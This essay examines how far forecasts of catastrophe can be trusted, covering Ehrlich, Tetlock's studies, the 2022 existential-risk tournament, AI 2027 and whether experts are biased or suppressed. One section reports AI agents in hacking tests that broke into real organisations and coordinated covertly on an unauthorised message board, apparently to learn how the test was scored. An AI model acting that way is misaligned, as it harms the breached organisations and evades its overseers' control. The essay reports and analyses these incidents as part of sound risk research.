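Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Famines in that decade, including those in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed an estimated few million people. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, his prediction was about 50 times too high. The world's population grew from about 3.7 billion to 4.4 billion over the decade. New varieties of wheat and rice, which farmers in Asia were already planting when the book came out, helped to feed the extra people.

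Ehrlich and his wife Anne defended the book in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009). They pointed out that its scenarios were stories for thinking about the future, not predictions, though they admitted that the timing was badly off. That defence is fair for the scenarios, but it doesn't cover the opening lines, which gave a forecast with no probability or condition. Ehrlich also supported a proposal to end American food aid to countries that seemed beyond saving, including India, which later grew enough grain for itself. A government that shared his certainty could have ended the aid and caused some of the deaths he predicted.

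One failure proves little about analysts of severe scenarios in general. One could just as easily pick successes, such as the projections of global warming that oil companies' own scientists made decades ago, or pandemic planners' warnings before Covid-19. A fair test needs forecasts collected before the outcomes were known.

### Experts and their confidence

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 such forecasts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They came from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. According to Nate Silver's summary of the data in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), about 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything through one big idea, as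 Ehrlich seemed to in 1968, did worse than those who drew on several ideas and doubted themselves. They did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field.

Tetlock later recruited volunteers for a forecasting competition that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011. The best 2% of them became the first superforecasters. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) draws the lesson that a forecaster's mindset, particularly a willingness to change one's mind when the facts change, matters more than expertise.

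Tetlock doesn't think his data show that regulators should ignore specialists, and he complains that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done. He also had a few forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked much further ahead, which nobody could score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters had estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and which countries' borders would change. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

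The specialists were clearly more accurate than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On borders there was no real difference, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists overestimated it less, even though the researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger they studied because it made their work look important.

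This is encouraging for people who study a particular danger, although the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and about a third of them were nuclear specialists. The finding also depends on how history turned out. The experts' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. Participants answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who believed in a 2% risk and one who believed in a 0.001% risk would both have answered zero, so a regulator can't use the study to decide which of them to trust.

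### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament let participants give such small numbers. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related fields. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in separate online groups of superforecasters and experts, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group so that the two could argue. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the results to estimate the danger of biological catastrophes. It treats the results as the gold standard but doesn't assume that they are correct.

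The medians for 2100 below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from a post on the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. In the AI questions, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
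| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The 3% figure often quoted as the view of AI experts is the median answer of 29 people. The two groups differed most over AI and least over nuclear war. People who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

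The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each participant predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, which is a different skill from predicting the future, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. Those who were best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.24% among the top fifth of the experts, but that group was only five people, and 0.088% among the top fifth of the superforecasters. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small social circle and have talked about forecasts with each other for years.

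The form of the question can also affect the estimates. The full report describes a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds, such as one in so many, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

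Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People are freer to do that when no result will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

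### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

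Parity overall concealed a large difference on AI. The institute looked up how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils in the world:

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
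| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models would produce all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to one, because multiplying the probabilities in each column gives about one in 500 for the experts and one in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

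The superforecasters' own answers suggest that correcting their view of AI progress would close only part of their gap with the experts on extinction risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement concerned what very capable AI would do. No outcome so far has tested that, so the experts' record on AI progress does not show that they are more reliable about extinction.

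The experts were not generally better than the superforecasters at predicting technology either. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was. It cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the superforecasters by a factor of about 30 and the experts by 60.

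The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other dangers, and none was statistically significant. A regulator therefore can't use short-range accuracy, as the institute had hoped, to decide whether the more worried participants are more or less believable about the distant questions.

Since then the institute has been surveying a standing panel of AI experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey's definition required AI to beat nearly all professionals at almost every kind of non-physical work. Assuming AGI does arrive, the experts' median forecast for its date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. According to another of the institute's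 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters sometimes err in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses forecasts for 2025 that turned out too high, although its author doesn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of it. In one survey, respondents expected the best AI system to solve 88% of the problems on a standard programming test by the end of 2025, but it solved 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenues of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

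### AI 2027, a year later

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe give a single number for a distant date and can't be checked before then. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is an exception. Written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, it describes month by month how AI might develop. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming in early 2027, then speed up AI research until they far surpass humans by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, they kill nearly everyone.

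In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things they could measure had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They had expected a score of 85% on the programming test by the middle of 2025, and the best system reached 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. But OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the $18 billion they had predicted, and they judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

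The end of 2027 was about 32 months away when the scenario appeared. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take about 49 months, which moves the arrival of superhuman AI to the middle of 2029. The forecasters expect the growth of computing power to slow, and after adjusting for that they put the end of the process in mid-2030.

The people who made these predictions also graded them, and the overall result depends on how they average the grades. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% of the predicted pace and the median is 84%. In a separate re-evaluation, AI Futures Project put the figure at about 70–90%. By all of these measures, progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but the scenario was closer to events than most people would have guessed in 2022.

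The grades in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* apply to the pace of progress, not to the catastrophe. A forecaster can be right about the pace without understanding whether it will lead to catastrophe. A reader commenting on a copy of the paper observed that test scores and revenues can be graded strictly, but whether an AI system really has the aims its makers intended can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

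### Agents that broke into real systems

AI models did breach organisations' systems in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity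 tests* (2026).

People who worry about losing control of AI had predicted something of this general kind. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking covers systems with ordinary objectives. Other writers had warned of reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score its work instead of doing what they wanted. The agents had an ordinary objective, went beyond what anyone had authorised, and seem to have been after the scoring. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project still thought it unclear how good AI systems were at hacking without human help.

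Before these incidents, nearly all the evidence had come from laboratories. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. The studies covered eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control, including reward hacking, strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment.

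They found six of the properties "weakly plausible". The evidence was mixed on self-copying and slightly against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. They also call loss of control itself weakly plausible, but this label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. It doesn't mean "unlikely", nor does it support an estimate of 3% or 10%.

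The most common weakness was that the studies were artificial. None in the review scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough experiment. They chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results, so the literature as a whole may be weaker than their sample.

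The 2026 incidents partly answer the complaint about artificiality, because the agents broke into real organisations. But the OpenAI agents were taking a test that called for hacking, and the Anthropic tests were misconfigured, so it is hard to tell how often agents would do this in ordinary work.

How much the incidents should change a regulator's estimate of the risk depends on who expected them. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find near-term events that would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A regulator who thought each group equally likely to be right would put it at about 10%. If, to use invented numbers, the concerned group had given a 90% chance to incidents like those of 2026 and the sceptics 30%,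 the regulator should now think the concerned group three times as likely to be right as the sceptics, and raise the estimate to about 15%. If both groups had given the incidents a 90% chance, the estimate should stay at about 10%.

The second case may be closer to the truth. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. A sceptic could have predicted that agents built to hack would sometimes hack the wrong target, and that their owners would then tighten the controls.

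The incidents also fall far short of the later steps in Carlsmith's chain, which start at more than $1 trillion in damage. Breaking into a company to understand a test doesn't show that a system would resist being shut down, or that it could defeat people trying to stop it. The incidents may even slightly lower the estimate for the later steps, since Carlsmith thought small accidents might frighten companies into acting. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is unclear whether a pause of that length makes later accidents less likely.

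### Why records say little about tail risks

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and few nearer events can stand in for the distant ones. Accuracy is also hard to judge when the dangers are rare, since someone who always predicts no catastrophe will have an excellent record until one happens. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

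Years without a catastrophe don't do much to discredit the pessimists either. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a 63.4% chance over a century, if the years are independent. But the chance of getting through any ten years without such a war is still about 90%, so a pessimist who accepts the 1% estimate would still expect a peaceful decade.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor try to work out how long it would take to catch someone who overestimates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before there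 is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks from a forecaster's record. They estimate that detecting one would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Someone who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores −0.22, someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and higher is better.

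Their result depends heavily on an assumption that organisers of a tournament can avoid, which is that F and G answer different questions. They don't calculate what happens without it, but the calculation is short. Call G's minimum *ε*, which is 0.01 here. For an event whose true probability *p* is below *ε*, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score is

*p* ln(*p*/*ε*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *ε*)).

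This averages about *ε*/4, or 0.0025, over values of *p* from 0 to *ε*. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event that rare, and F and G give the same answer on all the others. F's average lead across all questions is therefore *ε*²/4, or 0.000025.

That lead has to show through the noise. If the difference between the two scores has a variance of *v* per question and an average of *d*, F will come out ahead with 95% probability after about 2.7 × *v*/*d*² questions. (The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution.)

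When F and G answer different questions, *v* is about 0.5, because each score depends mostly on how hard the questions were and how they happened to turn out. The formula then gives 2.7 × 0.5/0.000025², or about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's order-of-magnitude estimate of a hundred million is, if anything, too low.

When F and G answer the same questions, the luck cancels out. Their scores are identical on 99 questions in 100, so *v* falls to about 0.000025, which happens to equal the lead. The number of questions becomes 2.7/0.000025, or about 110,000.

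The organisers can reduce the number of questions further by asking only about events with a true probability below 1%. The lead and the variance are then both a hundred times larger, so about 1,100 questions are enough.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Different for F and G, recalculated | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
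| The same for both | about 110,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same for both, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The last row is slightly optimistic because only five or six of 1,100 events with an average probability of 0.5% will happen, and a normal distribution describes such small counts badly. Allowing for this raises the logarithmic figure to about 1,400. Organisers also don't know the true probabilities, so they would have to pick the questions by rough judgment.

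Still, asking a thousand questions is practical. Organisers could ask whether each of many banks will fail next month, or whether each of many volcanoes will erupt, and learn within a year or so who habitually inflates small probabilities. The institute has scored only 38 questions. Identifying forecasters with smaller minimums takes more questions, about 110,000 for one who never gives a probability below one in 10,000, even if every question concerns an event rarer than that.

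So Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the existing records, but wrong that the error is undetectable in principle. Their other objection still holds after the recalculation, because someone who is good at predicting bank failures and eruptions may be no better than others at predicting whether people will lose control of AI.

They also worry that the scoring itself pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty, but one who says 1% when the truth is one in a million does not. A forecaster unsure of the probability does best by reporting the average of the values that seem possible. If one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100 seem equally likely, the middle value is one in 10,000, but the average is about one in 300.

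Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by a forecaster's true belief. But a regulator who multiplies probability by loss to get the expected loss needs the average. Nearly all of that average comes from the highest of the three values, which is also the hardest to confirm from a forecaster's record.

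## Are the people who give warnings biased, or are warnings suppressed?

Critics tend to examine the forecaster when they can't tell from the forecaster's record whether an estimate is too high. Some argue that the study of catastrophe attracts people who already expect one, and that their colleagues and funders then encourage them. Others argue that scientists and companies have reasons to keep quiet about dangers, so the warnings that reach a regulator are too few and too mild. The first argument could be true of some groups and the second of others, or each could be true of the same group at different times.

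### Who chooses to study catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to suspect that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then keep reinforcing that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might do terrible harm. Among AI safety researchers, a smaller and more insular group, a high "p(doom)" (slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe) seems to have become a way of showing commitment. Forecasting enthusiasts overlap with that group through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and counts AI among its main concerns.

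Events rarely correct beliefs about AI catastrophe, so people may keep their original opinions, whereas a few elections would expose forecasters who always favoured the incumbent. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect published estimates to act as anchors. If someone repeated the 2022 tournament, participants trying to predict each other's answers could start from the published medians, and their answers might converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

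In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) identify four activities that sustain the AI safety community: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. These activities both recruit members and produce the claims that members come to believe. The paper describes an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, follows the community's online forums and takes a job building language models. The student then notices that the same community increasingly shapes how companies, universities and governments think about AI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community's causes through a foundation. The community continued after his exchange went bankrupt and the foundation dissolved.

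The study explains how the belief spreads, but a true belief could spread in the same way. Epidemiologists also train each other and depend on a few large funders. AI safety may be more concentrated, though. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on "transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many of the researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from organisations close to effective altruism.

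Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI systems with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They think people who worry about rogue AI may over-interpret what a model does, as ape researchers over-interpreted what their animals did. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes making the field less insular by requiring researchers to publish their materials and document their methods, so that outsiders could challenge the claims without first earning the community's trust.

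### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that a small group has defined the danger on everyone's behalf. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential account of existential risk covers both human extinction and any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, a nuclear war that killed everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would both be existential catastrophes. Most people would probably not put them in the same category.

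Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to three beliefs: that technologically enhanced beings could live much better lives than present humans, that a universe with more total well-being is always better, and that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people alive now. They call this combination the techno-utopian approach and think few people hold it. In a survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes the second belief. The main research centres are in or near Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and wealthy donors support much of the work. Cremer and Kemp fear what they call response risk, the chance that people who believe the stakes are this high will recommend measures that do more harm than good.

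Most of this complaint is about *L*, the size of the loss, rather than *p*, its probability. Someone who counts trillions of unborn people will think a costly rule is worthwhile at a much lower probability of catastrophe than someone who counts only the living. A regulator can avoid that dispute by defining the harm as mass death or the collapse of society, which people with very different moral views want to prevent. The analysts might still overestimate the probability of mass death, but their views on the far future wouldn't show that they do.

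Money could affect the probabilities more directly if researchers were afraid to publish doubts. The 2021 version of *Democratising Risk* reported that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of it was for work on existential risk. In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. She said she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear was justified. Several grantmakers replied that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone, and one offered to fund more of it. Another reader thought much of the hostility arose because the paper was poorly argued. Even if the grantmakers are right, researchers can censor themselves for fear of losing funding.

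### Fifty worried scientists

Suppose 1,000 scientists each roughly estimate the probability that the grass-killing bacterium would cause a catastrophe. The median estimate is 1%, and about two-thirds of the estimates lie between 0.3% and 3%. Only the 50 most worried scientists go on to study the danger for a living. If the logarithms of the 1,000 estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest estimate among these 50 is about 6.6%, and their median is about 9.5%. A journalist who surveys "the experts" will accurately report that they put the risk near 10%, even though nobody has discovered anything about the bacterium.

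Selection raises the figure more when people disagree more to begin with. If two-thirds of the 1,000 had given estimates between 0.5% and 2%, the median of the 50 most worried would be about 4%. Opinions on AI vary much more than the estimates in either version of the example, so selection could have a larger effect there.

Now suppose the 50 scientists entered the field for reasons unrelated to worry, perhaps because they liked working with grasses. They began with estimates around 1%. After years of study they learned that the bacterium survives in dust and easily infects wild grasses, and they raised their estimates to the same 50 numbers as in the first case. A survey would give the same results in both cases. Surveying them more carefully wouldn't help, because the answers don't show how the scientists arrived at them.

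Other data could separate the two explanations:

| Median estimate | If worry led them into the field | If study changed their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The 50, on entering the field | about 9.5% | about 1% |
| The 50, five years later | about 9.5% | about 9.5% |
| 50 scientists drawn at random and paid to study the danger | stays near 1% | rises towards 9.5% |

The random draw gives the clearest answer, but if the chosen scientists became more worried, it wouldn't show why. New members of a field learn from evidence and also pick up their colleagues' opinions. To separate these influences, an organiser could have half of the randomly chosen scientists read the evidence alone while the other half joined the field's meetings and forums. If only the second half became worried, their colleagues would be a more likely explanation than the evidence.

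Training programmes for AI safety researchers could run an inexpensive version of this test. Transformer describes one such programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which pairs newcomers with mentors and now rejects most applicants. The organisers could ask all applicants for their estimates, then ask again two years later and compare the people they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. Both groups would have been worried enough to apply, so any later difference between them would probably come from the training. The closest existing evidence is the 2022 tournament, where four months of debate changed few minds. That fits selection better than learning, but the participants had settled views, and their debate is weak evidence about the effect of years of research.

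Even good evidence of selection would show only that the 50 people's agreement adds little evidence beyond whatever first made them worried. It wouldn't show that they were wrong. They may have been the most worried because they already knew more about grasses than the other 950.

Selection can also produce false reassurance. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes the managers of experimental facilities for choosing the scientists who judged whether the experiments were safe enough, and says that their views on acceptable risk might not be typical of the public or of risk specialists. If the company that sells the bacterium picks its advisers from the 50 least worried scientists, their median estimate will be about 0.1%. A regulator who consults both panels will get estimates of 10% and 0.1%, although both panels come from the same 1,000 people and neither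 has done any research. Surveying all 1,000 would solve the problem if the unworried ones replied, but they might not. Narayanan and Kapoor note that critics have raised this doubt about the best-known survey of AI researchers.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk from AI, but they find these less persuasive and don't discuss them, since nobody is using low estimates to demand restrictions. That is a defensible view of who bears the burden of persuasion, but it doesn't help a regulator find out whether the estimates are too high or too low.

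### Warnings that nobody wanted

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a case of suppression. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned his managers that the seals could fail and kill the crew. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after a NASA official said he was appalled. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

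NASA's management told the investigators that it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the investigators, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about one in 100 launches. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers were roughly right and the managers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The engineers also knew far more about the seals than anyone who overruled them. Analysts who study severe scenarios rarely know so much more than their critics.

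Warnings can also go unheard without any manager suppressing them. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) describes a "reputation trap", in which a subject becomes so disreputable that scientists who examine it with an open mind damage their own standing. Respected people therefore stay away, which seems to confirm that the subject is worthless. Price helped to found a centre in Cambridge for the study of existential risk, partly to lend respectability to dangers that other academics thought "a bit flakey". He points to Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who were ridiculed for proposing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel prize. The ridicule delayed better treatment for patients. If the unpopular idea concerned a new route to a pandemic, millions of people could die because of the delay.

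Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists dismissed the subject. Price argues that a failed replication can only justify a provisional rejection, so later positive results should have been considered, but scientists ignored them because they "knew" cold fusion was pseudoscience. He thinks even a 5% chance of a new source of clean energy would justify serious attention, since the research is cheap and missing a real effect would be a great loss.

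One objection is that scientists rejected cold fusion because of the evidence. *Nature* published several follow-up studies, one of which used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment, and none found any sign of fusion. Google later paid for new experiments at several universities. The researchers had good reason to hope for a positive result, but they reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence of the effect. A bad reputation like cold fusion's may fairly summarize thousands of hours of work, and it saves other scientists from repeating that work.

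Price has some support on the narrower point that cold fusion should have remained an open question. The Google researchers thought continued scepticism was justified, but they hadn't created the conditions in which cold fusion might occur, and they didn't rule it out. In 2004 a third of the reviewers on a US Department of Energy panel were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions, and nearly all of them favoured funding well-designed proposals. There is also evidence that the trap exists, whether or not cold fusion is real. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that others had considered the subject a career-ender, and a NASA team working on fusion inside metals insisted that its work was not cold fusion.

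His predictions show how hard it is to apply a low threshold. In 2015 he was impressed by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi, who claimed to have a working reactor. By 2019 he had conceded that Rossi hadn't produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty. Yet he went on to give at least an 80% probability to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet. Someone has to judge whether an unpopular claim reaches 5%, and the people most willing to look into it are likely to be those who already find it plausible. Google spent about $10 million on its search, and spending as much on each of a thousand unpopular claims would cost $10 billion.

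Price's argument supports giving unpopular analysts a hearing, and perhaps funding them to test their claims, but it doesn't by itself support acting on their estimates, because a mistaken ban may do far more harm than a wasted research grant.

AI risk may once have been in a reputation trap. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the community that worried about it as "very fringe". In 2023 a *Nature* editorial still called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering". Price thought this was reckless from a journal with no comparable expertise. The subject has since become popular among computer science students, and applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme have grown about twentyfold in three years. This change is better evidence that the subject's reputation has improved than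 that the risk is real, because an unpopular idea can escape the trap without being correct.

### Cautious scientists and companies that stress doubt

Some experts understate dangers without any outside pressure. In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underpredict the effects of warming. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic claim can make its author look unprofessional even when the evidence supports it. Critics also tend to judge a false alarm more harshly than an estimate that proves too low.

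Their argument fits the history of sea-level projections. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The IPCC disclosed this, but a reader who looked only at the numbers would have thought the top of the range was close to the worst case. Its 2013 range, which included some of that ice flow, was 26 to 82 centimetres.

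The pattern has exceptions. The IPCC's 2007 report also claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, an alarming error that the IPCC had to withdraw. Mainstream projections of average temperature have been fairly accurate. Scientists seem most likely to understate a risk when they know that a process exists but can't calculate its effect, so they leave it out of their estimate. Most extreme technological risks are like this. But the tendency to understate depends on what a community admires. Climate scientists may lose respect by sounding dramatic, whereas in parts of the AI safety community, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a low estimate is what surprises people.

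Companies have had a financial motive to dispute warnings about their products. In January 1954 American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers, after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer in mice. They told readers there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for more research. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product".

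ExxonMobil's own scientists understood global warming well while the company publicly stressed how uncertain it was. In 2000, for example, the company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares the projections that company scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, much like the projections of academic and government scientists.

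The percentages are the share of projections that matched later warming. They don't show that the company's scientists expected the collapse of civilisation, or that secret forecasts of other dangers would be as good. But they do show that an industry can hold sound evidence of a danger while emphasising doubt in public, so a regulator has a reason to ask for internal research as well as published studies. (A demand for more evidence can also be a way to delay a rule.)

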